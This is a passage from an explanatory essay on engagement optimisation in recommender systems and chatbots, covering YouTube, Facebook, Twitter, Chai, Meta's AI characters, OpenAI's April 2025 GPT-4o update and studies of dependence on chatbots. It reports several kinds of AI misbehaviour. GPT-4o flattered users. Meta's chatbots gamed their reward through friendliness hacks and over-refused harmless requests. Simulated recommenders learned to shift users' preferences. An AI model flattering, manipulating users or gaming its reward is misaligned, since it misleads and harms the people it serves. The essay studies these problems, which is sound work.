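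Asking people whether they are satisfied introduces a different bias, because the people who answer questions about an extreme channel are mostly those who chose to watch it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube responded by having human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm. A classifier learns from their ratings, and the recommender demotes whatever the classifier marks as "borderline", even if viewers are satisfied with it. After this began in 2019, Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

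Some of YouTube's figures are evidence against the idea that engagement rewards harmful content. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with not demoting them. Goodrow also says he has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average than others. YouTube has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the experiment. But the result is believable, because a ranker that maximises watch time on each showing can lower total watch time if people watch the videos it recommends and then leave the site in disgust.

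In principle, viewers can also correct the recommender themselves. YouTube has a "not interested" button like the one in Shirali's calculation, but 44% of the 300 American adults surveyed for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* did not know it existed. Among those who did know, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. In the paper's audit, users' controls had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

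### Facebook's change in 2018

Facebook went further and accepted a fall in engagement, at least for a while. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of its product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The news feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Ingram, in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*, reports that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook in the short term but thought the change would be better for users and the business in the long term.

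Facebook had already started showing less video in the last quarter of 2017, and VideoNuze's *Facebook Deemphasizes News Feed Video; Users’ Time Spent Drops* reports that this cut time spent on the site by 5%, or about 50 million hours a day. So a large company will sometimes reduce engagement on purpose. The figures also imply that users still spent about 950 million hours a day there.

Facebook used a points formula to rank posts by meaningful interaction. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.*, describe the formula from internal documents. A like was worth one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. People write long comments out of anger as well as affection, and Facebook's researchers warned that the formula was rewarding outrage. Staff of one political party in Poland told the company that the algorithm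 had led them to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

The Polish example is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, but it illustrates a harm that a short A/B test would miss. Such a test compares how users respond to the posts that exist at the time, so it can't measure how parties and publishers will write once they have learned which posts the formula ranks higher.

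### Twitter's ranking against what users say they want

The internal documents suggest that engagement ranking favours anger, but they don't show whether users like this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Twitter (now X) designed to find out. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets of tweets in random order, without being told which set a tweet came from.

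Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's influence from the user's own choice of accounts. The results are in standard deviations, and a plus sign means that the algorithm's list scored higher:

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

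The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made participants feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These differences are modest. If hostility scores followed a bell curve, a tweet from the algorithm's list would be the more hostile of a random pair about 57% of the time.

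Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that the engagement-based timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. But users in the audit only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen anyway. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests for retention and people return to what makes them feel good. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

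Ranking by what people say they want can favour their own political side. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Most of this bias disappeared when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets.

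The audit took one snapshot of each person's feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also recorded how people felt immediately after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

### Removing the platform or the algorithm

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) measured longer-lasting effects by paying people to leave Facebook. It studied about 1,700 users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less, and a randomly chosen group did so before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. Compared with the other users, they knew less about the news and were less polarised on political issues. Their well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher, enough to move a person from the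 50th to about the 54th percentile. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the other users.

A much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election found smaller gains. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.04. Social media therefore seems to worsen the average user's mood slightly, though the effect could be much larger for some people and absent for most.

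These experiments can't show what would happen if everybody left together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students about this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. They were willing to pay $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

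Estimates of consumer surplus are usually based on only the first of those questions, so they would record a $59 benefit from a product that the average user in this sample would have paid to be rid of. *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott and colleagues, traced overuse to habit and weak self-control. The students here may have full self-control and still be worse off, because staying away alone means missing what everyone else is doing. This motive applies less obviously to a chatbot, which people mostly use alone, although workers and students might feel the same about an assistant that all their competitors use.

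Leaving a platform removes friends, news and adverts along with the ranking algorithm. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Guess and colleagues switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for up to three months around the 2020 election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the algorithm was raising engagement, but the switch had no significant effect on how they felt about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues cite this null result as the main one in tension with their own. The design was limited because everybody else stayed on the ordinary feed, so publishers and politicians kept writing for the algorithm.

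*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a more recent field experiment. The experiment randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on several political questions became more conservative. The views of those who switched the other way did not shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If the same happens on other platforms, an experiment that switches an algorithm off, as on Facebook, could find no effect even though switching it on had one. Neither switch affected how much users disliked the other political side.

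Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on dislike of the other party, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in about 1,250 people's feeds for ten days before the 2024 election. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The intervention targeted one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed reorders all posts and may bring in as much bad material as it removes.

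The evidence that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people is weaker than is often assumed. Critics argued for years that the recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Later studies of real users, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they were already looking for such material. YouTube cites research of this kind in its defence. But Chen and colleagues (2023), who produced some of the best evidence, tracked people's browsing in 2020, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos. Their findings can't rule out that the earlier recommender led people to extreme videos, and nobody outside the company can now run that version again.

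### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

The X experiment raises the possibility that a recommender changes what people want, as well as responding to it. Whether training would favour such changes depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Suppose a viewer watches 5 minutes of an ordinary news clip and 4 minutes of an outraged one, but each outraged clip she sees adds 0.1 minutes to the time she will spend on the next outraged one. A system that maximises the next clip's watch time always chooses ordinary news. Over 50 clips, showing only ordinary news produces 250 minutes of watch time, while showing only outraged clips produces about 322. Outraged clips produce more total watch time over any run longer than 21 clips, so a system that optimises over all 50 will learn to increase her taste for outrage, even if nobody specifies that as an aim.

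*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a short-sighted training method gives only fragile protection against "auto-induced distributional shift", in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable.

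Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. A program trained only to maximise its score in the current round should therefore never cooperate, and under ordinary training, programs almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate scored well because they benefited from their earlier moves, so the loop copied them. With large populations, cooperation became common, even though each program was still learning only from the current round.

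In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and in this simulation it typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate. One remedy was to move each program between environments so that it could not benefit from its own past actions. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

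The researchers built drift into the simulation by assuming that seeing an article always increases interest in similar ones. The simulation shows that selection can reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how much real users change. Still, the outer loop closely resembles release selection. YouTube's 2016 model predicted watch time for one showing at a time, which is short-sighted. The A/B tests engineers used to tune it need not be short-sighted, because a test that runs for weeks can favour a version whose advantage comes from changing users' habits.

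Before releasing a recommender, companies could estimate how it would shift users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes learning from data how users' preferences respond to recommendations, then simulating a new recommender to estimate the shift it would cause. The method treats two sets of preferences as safe: those users started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. During training, it penalises the recommender for moving users' preferences too far from these. In simulations, the penalty kept users' preferences significantly closer to the safe ones.

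It is hard to decide which shifts in people's preferences to count as safe, because tastes also change when a recommender introduces people to something good. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them from choices, and the inference depends on a theory of how people choose.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Chatbot developers face almost the same shortage of good feedback as Covington and colleagues, who had billions of clicks and few considered judgements. Training a model to predict survey answers provides more feedback, but the predictions won't reflect problems that respondents don't notice or don't mind. The argument about many steps also applies to chatbots, perhaps more strongly. A developer who trains a chatbot on whole conversations or return visits gives it credit for later user behaviour that its earlier answers helped to cause.

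A recommender can only rank existing material. PPC Land reports that, according to a YouTube director, the current system gathers candidate videos when somebody opens the app and ranks them for that viewer. Click ranking could promote misleading fight videos only because creators had already made them, and Facebook's formula had its full effect only after publishers and political parties adapted to it. A language model writes its own answers, so training can move it directly to whatever wording scores well. Those answers go to one user at a time, and there may be no public post for an auditor to find.

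Recommenders also have no general ability to plan. YouTube's network gives each video a score, and if engineers remove a category of video, the network has no other way to show it to viewers. When YouTube changed the target in March 2012, views fell the same day, and nothing in the system acted to preserve the old behaviour. Fifteen years of recommender systems are good evidence that companies select for engagement and that engagement differs from what users want. But because a ranker could not pursue engagement as a goal, these systems provide no evidence about whether selection leads a system to do so.

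## Chatbots trained or chosen on ratings and return visits

One early way to make a chatbot more engaging was to rank its possible replies, much as YouTube ranks videos. A language model wrote several replies, a second model predicted which one would keep the user talking, and the app displayed that one. The earliest full public account of this method appears to be *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

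### Chai's experiments

Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. The company then used what users did after a reply to label how engaging it was, rather than paying annotators to judge.

A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. If that number is two, the first eight replies in a conversation of ten exchanges are labeled engaging and the last two unengaging. Such labels are free and plentiful but crude. A reply gets the same label whether the user left out of boredom or to make dinner, and a cliffhanger counts as much as a good answer if both keep the user writing.

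Chai trained a small reward model on these labels to estimate the chance that a conversation would continue after a given reply. For each user message, GPT-J wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N* sampling.

In A/B tests, adding a reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made a chatbot's conversations 51% longer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points. Choosing from sixteen candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 14%, but took four times as much computation per reply. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 70%, but the largest its text reports for a single test is 54%.

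Irvine and colleagues also compared three things a reward model could predict. They gave each version its own group of new users and followed the groups for thirty days. The changes are relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
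| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Predicting whether a user would reject a reply barely changed conversation length but raised retention about twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so that difference is probably real, but the advantage of predicting both events over predicting rejections alone could be due to chance.

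The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between the impulsive self, which prolongs a visit, and the reflective self, which decides whether to come back. The experiment didn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that people leave an app when they keep having to replace its replies.

The reward model only selected among replies that GPT-J would sometimes have written anyway. It never changed GPT-J's weights, so GPT-J could not have acquired a goal from the process, and switching the reward model off would have restored the original chatbot immediately. Chai's results are still strong evidence that a company can select for engagement. Irvine and colleagues described the work as a first step towards training the chatbot itself on the reward.

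They also did not measure whether anyone was better off. They measured conversation length, requests for replacement replies, star ratings and retention, and argued that engagement and entertainment were the critical properties for a social chatbot. When measuring length, they counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones make an average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,000 conversations ended within ten messages, but about 6,400 ran past 500 messages and about 530 ran past 5,000. The limit was statistically sensible, but it excluded the people most likely to have become dependent.

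### Meta's training on user signals

Meta went further and changed the model's weights, in an experiment where Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. Besides changing how often the chatbot said goodbye, the training made it more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks, although its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

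The moderate version gained about a third as many extra hearts as the aggressive one and lost only a quarter as much helpfulness. But the two broke safety rules at nearly the same rate on test prompts (12.8% and 12.7%), slightly more often than the baseline (11.4%). Han and colleagues say that "friendliness hacks" like the repeated goodbye strictly limit how far they optimise for hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only on answers that already score well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn no reward in an unfinished conversation.

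A larger project at Meta aimed at engagement from the start. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project's stated goal was to increase two metrics, "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is roughly the share of days in a test week on which a user engages with the characters, which makes it close to a measure of return visits. Depth is the amount of engagement among those who use the characters at all.

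Neither metric can serve directly as a training reward, because each measures a week of behaviour rather than a single reply. As an approximation, Nie and colleagues asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging and used a model of those preferences as the main reward. They also tried five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, as additional signals and found two reliable enough to keep. These were a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. The second is almost the same as the label Chai had used. Both signals helped select the best of several candidate replies to real users' messages, and the selected replies became training examples for the next version.

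Meta tested eight versions on the public between August 2024 and April 2025, each for seven days, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team also used A/B tests to choose training methods. It switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because the resulting model had 1.5% more breadth. The team also let characters decide when to send a picture, which was the main reason for a further 2.1% gain.

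The one failure was version 12, which lost 2.9% in depth and gained almost nothing in breadth. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%, but the reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Training had produced replies that scored well with one reward model but did not engage people. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning, and it tracks emojis, length and stock phrases such as "OMG" to stop training from inflating them.

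Here the engagement metric worked as a safeguard, because real users were unimpressed by replies that the reward model had scored too highly. It cannot catch replies that engage users but harm them, because those replies also do well on the metric. Meta also ran safety checks and measured how often characters violated their creators' instructions, a rate that fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. None of these measures shows whether users' lives were going better.

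### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o on users' approval and also selected it for how often users returned. The company released this version in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, and journalists have added many details from employees, most of them unnamed.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. In what it calls an early assessment, the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams inside the company blamed too much weight on exchanges that users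 had liked.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can together lead training to encourage flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the ratings reward adds 1.5 points. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, a flattering answer loses 0.75 points overall and training discourages it. Three changes then each move another 12 percentage points of the weight from the primary reward to ratings. A flattering answer loses 0.45 points after the first change and 0.15 after the second. After the third it gains 0.15, so training begins to encourage it. Engineers who tested each change separately against the original would have seen flattery lose points every time.

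Users' approval had been shaping GPT-4o long before this update, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reprinted in Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

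People who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, in what one of these people called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

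Staff used the name HH for the candidate that won the A/B tests. OpenAI confirms that the tests were favourable and that such tests include usage patterns, but does not mention return visits to HH in its posts. The claim that users came back to HH more often comes from four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. A member of the team said it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", and others were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. The company confirms that its release process had no sycophancy test, and that it launched the update because the users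 who tried it had responded well.

By then OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already said that the assistant exists to help users and should not flatter them or agree with them all the time, as Fortune pointed out. But OpenAI had no test for this behaviour, so the rule did not influence which version was chosen.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Some users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

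People in the test liked a model that the public ridiculed, probably because each tester saw only the flattery aimed at him. People who posted their conversations online discovered that ChatGPT called everyone a genius, which probably spoiled the compliment. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, and the average user may well have gone on liking HH until OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's posts include no usage figures for those days.

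Training produced a flattering candidate, and OpenAI then chose it for release over the other candidates and over the objections of the people who had noticed the problem. Training was probably the deeper cause of the failure, because the March version that OpenAI restored, which engineers called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them.

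OpenAI kept GG because going back any further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. This is a general weakness of choosing between whole versions, since a company that wants a version's better maths has to accept its flattery too. A good sycophancy test would have blocked HH and perhaps GG, but only a change in training could have produced a version with the new abilities and without the flattery.

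### After the rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this would help depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts return visits, the new measure might also have favoured HH, because people came back to HH more often. OpenAI made a more useful promise in its second post, where it said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

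GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

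Many users objected that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. One user told him on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were a measure of its success. OpenAI had corrected the behaviour, but it gave way to customers who had become attached to it. Sycophancy can become harder to remove the longer people have lived with it, unlike a fault that users dislike, which becomes easier to remove as more people notice it.

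OpenAI was also under pressure to grow. It began tracking usage systematically in early 2023, when Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, was helping to turn research into products. Turley said in an interview that the tracking was controversial because researchers asked why usage mattered. By October 2025, he was pointing all employees to a target of 5% more daily active users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack.

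The company still worked on safety while pursuing the target. In the same month, it said changes to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65%. Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions, and customers could choose from personalities that included "friendly" and "quirky". Letting people choose addresses part of the complaint about paternalism, but a user who picks the friendly version because it agrees with him is selecting for sycophancy himself.

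Schechner and colleagues report that Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. These were the signals that had caused the trouble. According to the same report, Altman thinks the company has mitigated the worst effects of the approach and can now enjoy its benefits. OpenAI says that it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances that feedback against expert review and safety testing. It has not published how much weight it gives each, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence users' approval now has.

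Growth nevertheless fell short of OpenAI's plans for a time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays reports from unnamed sources that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that subscriber losses remained a problem. ChatGPT has since passed one billion weekly users. The public figures do not separate the effect of the chatbot's manner on growth from the effects of better models, new features and competition.

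OpenAI announced that it would finally retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using the model every day. Fortune estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in late 2025 would be 800,000. Some GPT-4o users complained that GPT-5.2 had too many guardrails and discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model.

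The percentage is small, but it understates the demand for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. The removal also shows that a company can withdraw a model against the wishes of its most devoted users once there are few enough of them. OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner since then, for instance by cutting teaser-style phrasing. Such phrasing would be an obvious way to bring people back for another message.

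### Whether returning users show usefulness

Chai's experiments give some support to OpenAI's defence that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. The reward model that improved retention most relative to conversation length screened out replies people would reject. Similarly, a reward model trained on star ratings to predict at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to predict a perfect score had no clear effect. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. People evidently leave when a chatbot is slow or its replies are bad, and a company that watches for this will fix both problems.

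As engagement rose, Meta's characters also improved in ways users would presumably welcome. Between the first and fifteenth versions, the share of harmless requests the model refused fell from over 20% to under 5%. It also lectured less and produced fewer long blocks of unformatted text. These improvements probably account for some of the extra engagement, though Nie and colleagues do not estimate how much.

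HH is the best evidence against the defence that return visits measure usefulness. By that measure, HH was the most useful candidate OpenAI had, yet the company decided within three days that releasing it had been a mistake. A longer test might have shown people tiring of HH's flattery, which was extreme. But GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months after the rollback, in a version that OpenAI's chief executive considered sycophantic, and many people protested when OpenAI removed it.

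The defence also assumes that users bring the same requests to every version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people's requests depend on the answers they have already received. A model can therefore win an A/B test by encouraging requests it scores well on, without answering any request better.

Suppose, for example, that two versions of a chatbot each receive 2 hearts per 1,000 answers to personal messages and 0.5 per 1,000 answers to factual ones. With the old version, half of all messages are personal, so the average is 1.25 hearts per 1,000 answers. The new version is warmer and draws people into confiding in it, until 80% of messages are personal. Its average is 1.7, which is 36% higher, even though people like its answers to each kind of message no more than before. This could have happened in Han and colleagues' study, since hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations,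 but they did not report whether the mix of conversations changed.

Users' adaptation can also hide a real improvement. A model that has become much better at tax questions will gain little in a week-long test if its users have already learned not to ask about tax. *When Both Sides Adapt* argues that users may need to discover a new ability before an experiment can detect it. Short tests therefore favour changes that people notice in every conversation, such as a warmer tone, over improvements they have to look for.

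The strongest case for retention as a measure of benefit comes from mental health, where a treatment works only if the person keeps using it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the training of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Han and colleagues had warned that retention is hard to model, and Ash's developers deal with this by scoring whole conversations. They hold the opening message and a simulated user fixed so that only the chatbot's behaviour varies, and a model predicts from each finished conversation how likely the user is to return. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

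That association doesn't show that use caused the improvement. People who feel better may be more willing to continue, and people the chatbot doesn't help may leave. Retention is also an awkward target for any treatment that is supposed to end, because patients stop coming both when they recover and when they give up. Ash's developers optimise predicted return together with signals more closely related to welfare, which are meant to limit how the chatbot may bring people back.

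## What experiments show about dependence on chatbots

A count of return visits doesn't distinguish someone who is recovering with a chatbot's help from someone who can't stop using it. A company that measures only use therefore cannot detect dependence, which is reliance on an AI system that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces things the user values. By this definition, a translator who spends six hours a day with a chatbot is not dependent if she could go back to her dictionaries without much difficulty. Someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes a night is dependent if he has tried to stop and failed, or if the chats have replaced phone calls with his sister that he misses.

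Researchers could test for dependence directly by asking people to cut down and seeing how many manage it, much as the social media experiments paid people to leave. Chatbot studies mostly look for less direct signs. They use questionnaires about emotional dependence and problematic use, ask people how sad they are when the conversations end or whom they would rather confide in, or check whether they keep using the chatbot after the study stops requiring it. All of these signs can mislead, because people are also sad to lose things that are good for them.

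How hard it is to give up a chatbot also depends on what other support a person has. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues followed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had started with work or study tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost. Some worried about becoming dependent but kept using the chatbot because other support was too expensive or unavailable when they needed it.

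Someone in that position would probably score high on a dependence questionnaire, and taking the chatbot away might make her life worse. The interviews can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots this way.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to search more than 4 million conversations for emotional content, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were uncommon. They made up a large share of use only for a small group of heavy voice-mode users, according to OpenAI, as quoted in Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*. An average over all users would therefore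 reveal little about the people most likely to become dependent.

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week trial. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT every day and analysed the 981 who followed the instructions. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

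The random assignment had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In early coverage, Engadget reported that personal topics tended to make people lonelier in the short term and that general topics were more likely to increase emotional dependence. The paper's revised abstract no longer includes either claim.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Critics of chatbots quote this finding most readily, but it is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or something else may have caused both. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week of a study will probably be lonelier by the fourth and talk to the chatbot more in between. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for the breakup.

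*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* links voice to better well-being "when controlling for usage duration", but this result has the same problem, even though the researchers assigned voice at random. If voice changes how long people talk, then voice users and text users with equal minutes are no longer comparable groups.

The null result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether a month without it would have been better. The trial was also fairly small, with about 330 people in each of three groups. At that size, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. It would usually miss effects as small as those of leaving Facebook, which the deactivation experiments estimated at below 0.1 standard deviations.

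Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, returned to the same 981 people and did find that the assigned topic affected whom people said they would talk to about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could choose both). Among those assigned non-personal topics, neither share changed by more than two percentage points. Among those who could talk about anything, the share choosing an AI rose by 9.5 percentage points.

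These groups were not well matched at the start. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group, and random groups of about 330 would rarely differ by that much. The study enrolled 2,539 people, so most of them dropped out or were excluded for breaking a rule. Perhaps people who disliked the idea of discussing their lives with a machine were more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, but they could not adjust for every other difference that may have accompanied it.

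Their shorter experiments have less of this problem. After saying whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human stranger, 944 people were randomly assigned to one or the other and spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect was about as strong among people who had asked for a human.

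Some of this is ordinary learning. People assigned to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and people who had asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had expected. A friend might have done better than a stranger. A person who changes their mind about a product after trying it is not showing dependence, and the change becomes displacement only if they talk less to the people they care about. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would do. In the month-long trial, the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much participants socialised.

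### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

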